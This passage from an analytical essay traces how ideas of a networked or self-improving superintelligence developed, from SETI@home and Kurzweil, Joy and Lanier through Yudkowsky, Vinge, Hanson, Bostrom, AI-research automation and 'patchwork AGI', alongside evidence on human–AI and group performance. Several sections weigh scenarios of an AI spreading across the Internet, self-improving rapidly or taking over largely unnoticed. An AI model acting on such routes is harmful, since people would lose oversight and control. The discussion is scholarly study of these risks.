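Supercomputers of the period avoided these problems by keeping the processors close together. In ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, neighbouring processors could exchange hundreds of millions of bytes per second, with delays far below a thousandth of a second. An AI wouldn't have to copy the brain's wiring, and a different design might need much less communication. But somebody would have to invent that design, so spare computers alone would not be enough.

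### SETI@home

Some work needs almost no communication between computers. Kurzweil's book mentions Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley who in 1997 used 250 small computers to break a 40-bit code in three and a half hours. One of those machines alone would have needed about five weeks.

SETI@home did something similar on a much larger scale. The University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 1999 to look for radio signals from other civilisations. Volunteers installed a screen saver that analysed recordings from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico while their computers were idle. The project divided the recordings into pieces of about 350,000 bytes. A modem could download a piece in under a minute, and a home computer then worked on it for many hours before returning a very short result. No computer needed results from another. The project gave the same piece to more than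 one volunteer, which helped it catch errors and cheating.

More than three million people had joined by 2002, when the project's director, David Anderson, and his colleagues described it in *SETI@home* and called it the largest computation ever performed. Over the year from July 2001, it averaged about 27 trillion arithmetic operations per second. That was about a quarter of a human brain's computing power by Moravec's estimate and little more than a thousandth by Kurzweil's. Most people on the Internet hadn't joined, and many participants quit or switched their computers off at night.

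Harvesting spare computing power eventually reached the scale Kurzweil predicted. In 2009, Folding@home, a similar project that simulates proteins, had about a quarter of the capacity he estimated for a human brain. In March 2020, when volunteers joined to help with coronavirus research, it passed a billion billion operations per second, or fifty times his estimate, but it still only simulated proteins, as it was programmed to do.

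### Training AI in one place or many

Training a large neural network is harder to divide among computers than a search for radio signals. In the usual method, thousands of chips learn from different examples and then pool their corrections, so they all start the next step with the same model. The corrections are about as big as the model. For a model with 72 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, sending the corrections once over a home connection of a billion bits per second would take 19 minutes, and a training run can have many thousands of steps.

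AI companies have therefore put their chips together in huge buildings and connected some of these buildings with private high-speed lines. The largest operating site in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That would power 9.5 million home computers at 100 watts each, equal to the number of hosts on the Internet in January 1996.

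Training over ordinary Internet connections is possible if the computers communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to improve a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), called INTELLECT-2. These machines ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, and other computers used the results to train it. Each attempt was independent of the others, like a piece of telescope data. For the larger INTELLECT-3, released later that year, the company used 512 chips in a single cluster.

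Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, went further in 2026. Its developers trained it from scratch over the Internet, with contributors who could join or leave during the run, and compressed the updates more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence for the hardware claim, though the contributors supplied powerful AI servers rather than the idle desktops Kurzweil had in mind. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading companies' runs.

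### Bill Joy's alarm

Kurzweil's predictions frightened Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and one of the people behind Jini. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Joy had assumed that intelligent robots were a long way off, but he came to believe that computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030, enough to make Kurzweil's and Moravec's plans possible.

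Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one self-copying machine can become many. He proposed that people give up some kinds of research. He was much less afraid of the network, where he thought a program copying itself out of control could at worst disable computers or bring down a service. That judgement makes sense for a virus, but it doesn't cover a program intelligent enough to order equipment and hire people, as Clemmensen's would have done.

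Kurzweil had accepted in the book that the risks were real. When Molly asks whether he would risk the survival of humanity for a "spiritual quest", he answers, "Yeah, basically", and admits that he can't easily show that the gains are worth it. In later essays he replied to Joy that a general ban would drive research underground, away from the people who could develop defences. He pointed to computer viruses, which had not destroyed the Internet because programmers kept producing protection against them.

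The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring. Defenders against computer viruses can learn from failure because users can restore lost files from a copy. Kurzweil's own chapter on 2019 describes a former student who releases an altered flu virus in Oklahoma. The government's first batches of the antidote are contaminated, and 16,000 people die during the delay.

### Jaron Lanier's doubts about software

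Lanier thought Joy and Kurzweil both expected too much of computers. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacks a set of beliefs he calls "cybernetic totalism", including that people are patterns of information and that computers will transform life and matter by about 2020. He objected that somebody would first have to write the software, and that people had shown no sign that they could. He thought believers avoided this problem by hoping that programs would evolve intelligence by themselves. Real computers crash, and engineers often can't replace an old design because too much else depends on it. Lanier even saw an advantage in this, because software bad enough to keep near-immortality expensive might also keep the weapons Joy feared expensive.

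Kurzweil answered that complex software could be very reliable, as in the programs that land aircraft, and that old designs had not stopped the Internet from growing. His specific plan for writing the software of intelligence was to study the brain, and he complained that Lanier hadn't mentioned it. Kurzweil now expected the hardware by 2020, the software by about 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050.

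But he conceded that software improved more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while processors' value for money doubled every year. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times more productive and processors about a billion times better value. This is a milder version of Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint, and it fits Lanier's complaint fairly well. Kurzweil's best reply was that programs that learn don't need a programmer to write every rule. Later AI supports this, though its methods didn't come mainly from studying the brain.

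Lanier also distrusted the usual test of machine intelligence, which is whether people can distinguish a computer from a person. If they can't, the computer may have become cleverer, or they may have lowered their standards. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they didn't need to improve the ratings that simple credit-rating programs gave them. The same thing could happen with a global brain if users adapted to the network's limitations and then credited it with understanding them. On the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg wasn't very impressed by the essay as a whole, but he agreed that much writing about the technological future was badly thought out, and admitted that he had produced some of it.

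Lanier compared trying to prove that a computer, "or perhaps" the Internet, could be sentient to trying to prove that God exists. Kurzweil partly agreed. He thought no instrument could detect subjective experience unless its designers had built philosophical assumptions into it, so whether machines are conscious is partly a philosophical question. If he is right, engineers might one day show that the Internet was pursuing a goal nobody had given it, but measurement alone could not show that it was conscious.

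## How later theories of takeoff used or dropped the network route

In September 1998 Yudkowsky thought a substantial fraction of the Internet would be enough hardware for a superhuman mind. Within about eighteen months he had given up the idea of running one there. Other takeoff theorists made a similar change, keeping the idea that a machine could improve itself at a runaway pace but mostly coming to see the network as equipment. Messages and acknowledgements show that some of their ideas came directly from the debates of the 1990s, while others only resemble ideas from those debates.

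### From a planetary computer to a seed AI

Yudkowsky's design for a self-improving seed AI grew out of Hanson's debate. Max More doubted that AI would rapidly become superhuman, and Yudkowsky began his answer by listing the properties of an AI that would settle the question. He then realised that the list needed its own page. He credits More in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), the message in which he shared an unfinished version of the page with the Extropians mailing list on 7 September.

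*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998), a companion page, describes the growth of a seed AI using three quantities: its intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent AI can write better code, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. Its computing power stays at a fixed maximum for months at a time, "even if that maximum is the entire Internet". The theory treats the Internet only as a possible source of computing power, no longer as something that thinks.

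The AI takes off if each gain leads to another at least as large. If the gains shrink quickly, it has "bottlenecked". Yudkowsky expected the AI to bottleneck below human level, where it could speed up parts of its program but not redesign the whole, and then to rise sharply past human intelligence. He admitted that More could be right, since people all have roughly the same intelligence and that level might be a barrier for any mind.

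He was also very unsure how much computing power the AI would need. A crude seed AI might use a tenth of the Internet of 2018 and still run at "glacial speeds", while an efficient one might run on the Internet of 1998. This range was so wide that the theory was little help in predicting when a takeoff would start.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky still wanted to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running" the final program. He worried that people would stop buying faster chips because new software no longer needed them, and that the hardware industry would suffer. But *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) abandons running that program across the Internet, previously a major part of the plan. His main reason was political. A program on millions of computers would need publicity and would be a tempting target for protesters and legislators. He could instead quietly rent a supercomputer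 for a few days, which might cost a couple of million dollars.

The plan still used the network in two ways. Volunteers around the world would help write the software, as they had for Linux, and Yudkowsky expected them to contribute "intelligence as well as labor". The AI programs on people's computers would also share useful tricks through a "Planetary AI Pool". He didn't think the pool would be a mind, because the programs would have no "global intelligence" and the pool would be no cleverer than its best program. In case he was wrong, he still asked for these programs to have safe goals. He also suggested that all the world's public software might later merge into a "World Wide Program", but he mentioned this mostly in case somebody wanted to talk to *Wired* about it.

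Soon the plan no longer included even the volunteers. In July 2000, Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to a note added to the plan, a private team would now design the seed AI, because a better understanding of the problem might let them do it with fewer resources.

The plan does borrow the "self-optimizing compiler" from Clemmensen, whom Yudkowsky credits for it. This program translates software into its most efficient form and can do the same to itself. It was the part of Clemmensen's scenario that didn't need the Internet. In January 2002 Damien Broderick reposted Clemmensen's essay to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started for people already comfortable with the most extreme ideas about the future, but by then the Institute had no use for the rest of his scenario.

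Yudkowsky also took much of his vocabulary from Vinge's fiction. His successful AIs "Transcend" and become "Powers", his slow ones resemble the Mailman, and large software projects suffer from "Slow Zone problems". He took no terms from Vinge's line about networks waking up with their users. Broderick rejected that idea outright, writing in *Excerpts from The Spike* that the world telephone network, despite its billions of switches, will never "wake up" on reaching some critical density.

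### A mind that reaches the Internet later

In May 2001, James Rogers argued on the Extropians list that slow connections ruled out every plausible design for an Internet AI. He wrote that adding computers to a distributed system helps only up to a point, after which performance falls, and that an AI on the Internet would reach that point very early. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't want to develop an AI there at first, but he thought a mature AI that had started on a tightly connected group of computers could adapt to the Internet fairly easily.

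Yudkowsky said the adapted mind's largest fast thought would be no bigger than before, but it could also have very large slow thoughts, or huge numbers of small fast ones. He accepted that messages would be extremely slow compared with the processors, but did not think this showed how much intelligence would be lost, since the AI could reorganise its thinking around the delays.

Rogers's objection seems stronger for a mind that is still developing. Yudkowsky's answer depends on an AI that is already good at redesigning itself, so it can't explain how the Internet would help produce such an AI. Clemmensen had expected the Internet to turn a slightly superhuman intelligence into a vastly superhuman one within hours, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as a place a mind might move to once it had developed.

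The Institute also preferred a designed mind for safety reasons. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes how to design an AI that would be benevolent towards people. He later argued on his website that such an AI's first goals would matter greatly. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, he wrote, because he doesn't want anyone killed. An AI able to rewrite itself would likewise tend to keep its original goals, so the first such mind might decide the future.

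Yudkowsky doesn't apply this argument to the network, but it is a reason not to rely on it, because nobody chooses the goals of a mind that appears unplanned, and a mind made of users would inherit whatever they wanted. He also says on the website that he considers everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, including the Internet plan and the early work on seed AI.

### Vinge's later lists

Vinge kept the network among his routes to the Singularity and also gave it a part in making the change safer. Vinge (2005) adds that people may dispute when a soft takeoff began and ended, and that a hard takeoff would come without obvious warning. It might result from an innocent experiment, a marketing success or the last stage of an arms race. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff.

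His hope for a soft takeoff rested on intelligence amplification (IA) and the Internet, which could allow "very large numbers of thoughtful people" to follow events and give advice. He said that humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom. The networked crowd, which in 1993 might have become the superhuman mind, might now also supervise one. This would be possible only in a soft takeoff, because 100 hours would barely give a few thousand people time to agree on what to discuss.

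The same talk lists an Internet that "itself attains unquestioned life and intelligence" as a possible route. Vinge cites Stock's *Metaman*, in which people are part of the organism, but his own wording leaves people out. He separated the two ideas more clearly in a 2008 essay in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which gave five scenarios. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes them: AI, IA, biomedical improvement of the brain, the Internet, and Digital Gaia, his new name for a network of small processors embedded in everyday objects.

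| Year | The network with its users | Embedded processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | They may "wake up" as a superhuman entity | Not a separate route |
| 2005 | The Internet attains life and intelligence, with users unmentioned | Might be "aggressively successful" |
| 2008 | Effective enough to count as a superhuman being | Effective enough to count as a superhuman being |
| 2010 | Already changing human culture, but limited by the number of people | A "clearcut, credible path" |

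The 2008 wording is more careful than the 1993 wording. The network only has to work well enough for people to consider it a superhuman being; it doesn't have to wake up. This avoids the question of consciousness, but it makes the claim depend on what observers are willing to call a being. Damien Sullivan had been willing to say something similar about Western economies ten years earlier.

Vinge's example of a hard takeoff in the 2008 essay begins with a research group rather than a network. The group tries different settings for its theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. He supports this partly with the Slammer worm, which infected tens of thousands of computers in about ten minutes in 2003. The worm is good evidence that software can spread quickly, and it shows how an intelligent program might get around the world. But every copy was as simple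 as the first, so the worm doesn't show how a program would become more intelligent as it spread.

By 2010 Vinge had a numerical reason to expect more from the network's machines than from its people. He told a conference on applied AI that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people "no matter how effective the networks", while the machine side has much more room to grow. About two billion people were online then, so connecting everybody else could multiply their number by only three or four. Vinge (2010) still hoped that people in the network could guide what happened, and suggested that later minds would want to keep ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" against disasters.

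The argument about numbers is persuasive, but it concerns the size of the network rather than how well its parts work together. A thermostat with an Internet connection adds a processor to the network but contributes little to its thinking. Digital Gaia would need software to make billions of such devices behave as one system, and Vinge's 2010 notes don't describe any. Vinge refers instead to science-fiction novels by Karl Schroeder, including one in which motes of dust evolve an aircraft on request.

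### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is a sound effect for an AI suddenly taking off.) Both men thought machines could eventually transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of everybody else.

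Hanson's position had changed little since the mailing list. In September 1996 he told Clemmensen that people had already tried "tightly integrated self-augmentation groups", with poor success, and that progress depended on many small improvements across the whole economy. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) treats explosive growth as a question of investment. At ordinary rates of return, people's preference for spending now limits how much they save. If returns rose high enough, saving would instead be limited by the world's total wealth, and the economy would grow much faster. Hanson estimated from historical trends that this might happen in about a century and a half.

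In 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools that can improve one another and that it expects to use them to overtake the rest of the world economy. An investor would want to know why the company's tools should improve so much faster than everybody else's. Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, which is very close to Clemmensen's plan. The team's inventions changed the world, but mainly after other organisations had adopted and developed them.

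Yudkowsky thought that tools were a poor comparison for a mind that does the improving itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the debate, he considers what would happen if Intel's engineers had far better computers. He guesses that chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because the speed of the computers isn't what limits the research and the engineers themselves stay the same. If the chips ran the engineers' minds, each new generation of chips would speed up the people designing the next.

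This is a good answer to Sullivan's 1998 point that better chips already help design chips, but More's objection about the time needed for manufacturing and testing still applies.

Hanson expected AI to need a huge stock of knowledge and methods, which many teams would develop and trade. A project that kept its work secret would have to produce everything alone, so it would fall behind those that shared. He also thought copies of human brains running on computers might come before a designed AI. His view allowed for rapid change. In *IEEE Spectrum* that year, he used earlier jumps in the growth rate to estimate that a new one might shorten the world economy's doubling time from fifteen years to between a week and a month. Parts of such a transition would be hard to call soft by Vinge's definition.

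Hanson's side keeps the most defensible part of the collective claim, that useful knowledge is spread among many people and organisations, who can do together what none could do alone. He has little need for the rest of the claim. His economy has no goal of its own and doesn't become conscious, and it would work by trade with or without the Internet. Heylighen hoped that better connections would make society more like a brain, while Hanson saw a market that could already coordinate specialists without becoming a brain, and would still do so when the specialists were machines.

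The debate ended without agreement, partly because neither side could measure how much one improvement helps produce the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats this return on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem and devotes a section to local and distributed explosions. Since then, several companies have competed at the frontier of AI and learnt a great deal from one another's methods, as Hanson expected. But their best systems are large general-purpose models, whereas he had expected more from gradually accumulating specialised knowledge.

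### Bostrom's account of networks and takeoff

Bostrom discussed dangerous superintelligences on the Extropians list in 1996, and Hanson invited him to comment in 1998. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) lists networks and organisations among the possible routes to superintelligence, alongside AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and links between brains and computers. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many general fields. Better communication, institutions and software could move humanity towards this.

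He thinks improved networks might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence on their own, but are more likely to help people solve other problems, including how to build AI. A collective does best on work it can divide. If a problem needs one person to hold several difficult ideas in mind at once, adding people may not help.

Bostrom credits Vinge with the suggestion that the Internet could wake up. He considers the objection that intelligence is hard enough to engineer and is most unlikely to appear by accident. In his more plausible version, people spend years improving search, data formats and software agents, until the Web has everything it needs except one ingredient. When somebody supplies it, the system "blazes up" into superintelligence. Bostrom points out that this scenario becomes a form of the AI route.

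Clemmensen had described nearly the same thing in October 1996, when he wrote that the Internet might enter a "super-critical condition" in which one seed, such as a new decision-support package, could set off a sudden change. Bostrom was writing to the same list that year and may have read the message, but the likeness alone doesn't show that he took the idea from it. Hanson answered at the time that machines had been joining the Internet for years with no visible takeoff, so anyone who expected one needed to say what was missing and why it should have such a large effect. His answer applies to both versions.

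For the speed of takeoff, Bostrom uses a simple formula:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 10 units, the system gains 10 points a year as long as those numbers stay the same.

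If the system also contributes effort equal to its own intelligence, then at a level of 100 it supplies as much as the researchers do, and the gain doubles to 20 points a year. At 300 the gain is 40 points a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, the total effort doubles about every seven years, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be even faster. But if recalcitrance rises in step with the total effort, the system keeps gaining 20 points a year however intelligent it becomes.

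Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the stage at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He thought recalcitrance might be low around that time, and considered a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, more likely than a slow one lasting decades or centuries. He judged organisations to have high recalcitrance. He noted that enormous effort goes into improving them, yet humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of per cent a year; at 2%, it would take 35 years to double. He argued that even radical reform could produce only a slow takeoff, because organisations run by people work at human speed. He thought the Internet was easier to improve, but expected further improvement to become harder after easy gains such as e-mail and search engines.

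The formula shows that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about recalcitrance, but it doesn't settle their argument, because anyone who disagrees about the speed can put in a different value. It also gives a better reason than Yudkowsky's political one for dropping the network route, since the most intelligent parts of such a network are people, whose recalcitrance is high.

### AI that automates AI research

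By 2025 AI was writing a growing share of the code at the companies that built it, and the debate had narrowed to whether it could take over the rest of their research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the case that progress could run away if AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, even with a fixed supply of computers. Progress would speed up if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the quality of the software, because the better software would supply more effort than the next doubling required.

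Forethought's argument needs only ordinary improvements that feed back strongly into further progress, not a sudden breakthrough. This answers Hanson's old complaint about imagined "big wins". It also reverses the common 1990s assumption, shared by Goertzel, Kurzweil and others, that progress would depend on more computing power. In Forethought's scenario, a company could become far more capable without buying more chips. Governments that monitored AI by counting chips would then miss much of what was happening, so Forethought suggests that they also monitor the companies' research.

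The main objection is that artificial researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If a thousand of them have ideas but the data centre can test only ten a day, most of the ideas have to wait. Hanson had said much the same about the "grunge work" of trying things out. Supporters reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. That is plausible up to a point, but nobody knows how far it could make up for limited computing power.

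The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid change. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional leading company whose AI systems speed up its own research. Each generation does more of the work of building the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. A scenario like this can show that the steps are consistent with each other, but its speed depends on the group's estimates of how much each generation would speed up the research.

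Writing code is also only one part of research. If people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, their work can slow the whole process, as it would have slowed Clemmensen's student.

Theorists who expect a gradual takeoff still assume, as Hanson and More did, that progress depends on experiments, money and organisations as well as clever researchers. Those who expect a runaway keep Good's argument almost intact, along with Yudkowsky's assumption that a single project could get far ahead. They have dropped the lone programmer and the borrowed computers, since the work now happens in a few companies' own data centres. They have also brought back a kind of collective, in which the researchers are usually a very large number of copies of an AI, working together over fast connections, with few or no people among them.

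## How well networks of people and AI agents have performed

Takeoff theorists mostly lost interest in people joined by a network, but such groups have since had many chances to show what they can do. Few of the famous cases compare the group with its best member or with the same people working apart, so much of the evidence that groups outperform their members is indirect. Who coordinated the group also matters, because a crowd that follows one able leader is less like a mind than a crowd that organises itself.

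### Kasparov against the Internet

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game against anyone with an Internet connection. Microsoft hosted it on its MSN Gaming Zone. Kasparov played White, and Black played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

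Kasparov could easily have beaten nearly all of those voters, so they did far better together than they would have alone. Voting by itself doesn't explain this, because another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had beaten an Internet crowd in 32 moves in 1996. That game was much faster and left little time for discussion. Kasparov's opponents had about a day for each move, a bulletin board for analysing the position, and four young players whom Microsoft had appointed to recommend moves.

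Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was one of the four. She and her helpers collected the best analysis from the bulletin board, checked it, and added it to a tree of possible continuations that everyone could use. Grandmasters in St Petersburg contributed too, and many participants ran chess programs at home. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd voted for Krush's recommendation every time.

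The crowd therefore probably played better than its most active members could have alone, since it held Kasparov level for most of the game and Krush was a much weaker player than he was. But she did much of the coordinating, and the vote mainly approved the result. Her leadership was the one important element that nobody had planned. Microsoft had given the four advisers equal standing, and the voters chose to follow her because her analysis was good.

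The arrangement failed in a difficult endgame. At move 51, voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendation, and one participant later claimed to have rigged the vote with extra ballots. At move 58, her recommendation reached the website too late. Kasparov later admitted reading the public bulletin board where his opponents had to discuss their plans. A single player needs no vote and can keep plans private.

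### Mathematics on a blog

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. To find out, he invited readers to work in the comments on a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which two mathematicians had proved in 1991 with advanced methods from another field. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who marks a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small the share, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

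Gowers asked people to post short comments with half-formed ideas rather than work on the problem alone. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and he then announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, under the pen name D. H. J. Polymath.

Calling the project "massively" collaborative was an exaggeration, since it had 27 participants. Two of them, Gowers and Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal, and either might have found the proof alone, though probably not in 37 days. They also did much of the coordinating by hosting the discussion and summarizing its progress.

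Later Polymath projects allow a better comparison, because individuals were working on the same questions. In 2010 a group worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones, and got stuck. Tao solved it alone in 2015. He used a step the group had worked out, and he saw how to finish after a reader of his blog pointed out a connection with his recent research.

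In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group cut that figure to 4,680 within months. Then James Maynard, working independently, found a different method that brought it down to 600. Maynard joined the group, which used his method to reach 246.

In both cases one person supplied the decisive idea, and the group was very good at doing the work that led up to it or at getting further results from it. That fits Bostrom's view that collectives do best on work they can divide. The two cases are good evidence that a network makes mathematicians more productive, but weaker evidence that the network itself has ideas. The groups also had definite goals, but only because an organiser had picked a problem and asked for volunteers.

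### Chess teams of people and computers

Vinge's 1993 list of projects included allowing human–computer teams in chess tournaments. In June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player consulting a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

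In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included the chess supercomputer Hydra and several grandmasters who had machines to help them. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and knew how to direct them. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with machines could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who worked badly with machines.

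One tournament is a small sample, but teams of humans and programs kept their lead for some years. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 freestyle chess event the mixed teams won 53 games and the unaided programs 42. The margin was already modest by then, and in 2017 an unaided program won a major freestyle tournament. Correspondence players may still consult programs, but almost all of their top-level games now end in draws, so the human partner can add little.

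Chess teams are the clearest case of a group of people and machines outperforming its best member, and also of that advantage fading, because the computers improved every year and the people didn't. I. J. Good had expected such partnerships to lead only until somebody built a superior machine. In chess that took roughly two decades, counting from the 1998 match in León.

### Human–AI teams outside chess

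Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested whether the same holds for other work in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The latter difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but statistically significant.

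The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This is probably because a person has to decide when to overrule the AI. People who are better at the task can usually tell when the AI is wrong, while those who are worse at it often overrule correct answers. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work.

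The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used systems far weaker than today's. Newer trials have mostly had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those who could not, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

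*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a trial in which 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39. Once one person had AI, adding a second improved the average result very little, although pairs with AI were more likely to produce one of the very best ideas. The trial didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

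### Can a group have an IQ?

Psychologists have also asked whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people are. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the rest. Woolley and colleagues found that a single statistical factor, which they named *c*, accounted for 43% of the differences between groups in the first of two studies. This factor resembles the general factor that psychologists find in individual intelligence tests.

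Groups' *c* scores correlated only weakly with their members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Scores were higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, in groups that shared the talking evenly, and in groups with more women. The finding about sharing the talking is consistent with Heylighen's view that committees fail because one person talks while nobody listens to the rest. Engel and colleagues (2014) found that skill at reading emotions predicted *c* about as well in groups that met only through text chat as in groups that met in person.

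Others have had trouble repeating these results. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not as Smart as We Think*, found no general factor in groups that worked together by computer. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, found a general factor in three studies with 312 people, but individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking and the number of women explained none. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from six samples, including the original ones, and argued that they gave little support for a general factor. They suspected that some groups hadn't tried very hard, which would lower their scores on every task and make the tasks look related.

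Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, answered with a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They found support for the general factor, and found that how a group works together predicts its score better than its members' skill does. The sample is impressively large, but Woolley and one of her original colleagues co-wrote the paper and had run many of the studies, so a large replication by sceptics would be more convincing. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some groups are better than others at a range of tasks, but the evidence that their members' intelligence hardly matters is much weaker.

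The dispute matters less for the collective claim than it might seem, because the factor *c* compares groups with other groups. A group could have the highest *c* and still do worse than its smartest member would have done alone.

### Patchwork AGI

A network's members can now be AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Their main concern is that safety research nearly always assumes a single powerful system.

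In one example, somebody wants a financial report. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Like a firm in Damien Sullivan's account of the economy, the group can do something that none of its members can.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and someone could give all the tools to one agent. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists would be cheaper, and that dividing the work gets round the limit on how much text one agent can handle at a time. Both are reasonable grounds for a business to use several agents, but they don't show that several agents are cleverer than one. Single agents have also improved a great deal. According to the paper, most models managed only software tasks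 that take a person less than three hours. A year after it appeared, single agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Tomašev and colleagues think the patchwork could form gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning tasks. The sudden version has the same structure as Clemmensen's seed crystal and Bostrom's missing ingredient. The patchwork might also form without a central coordinator, as agents found one another and bought or borrowed skills. People might remain in it, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives, whereas in Vinge's network people did most of the thinking.

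Unlike Mayer-Kress and Barczys, they suggest a usable test. A patchwork AGI would exist when a network of agents could routinely solve problems that no agent in it could solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. They admit that such an AGI might have no clear moment of arrival and that people might not notice it at once.

### When several agents beat one

In 2025 Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a lead agent with several assistants scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the group's advantage may therefore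 have come from doing more work, which one agent could also have done with more time.

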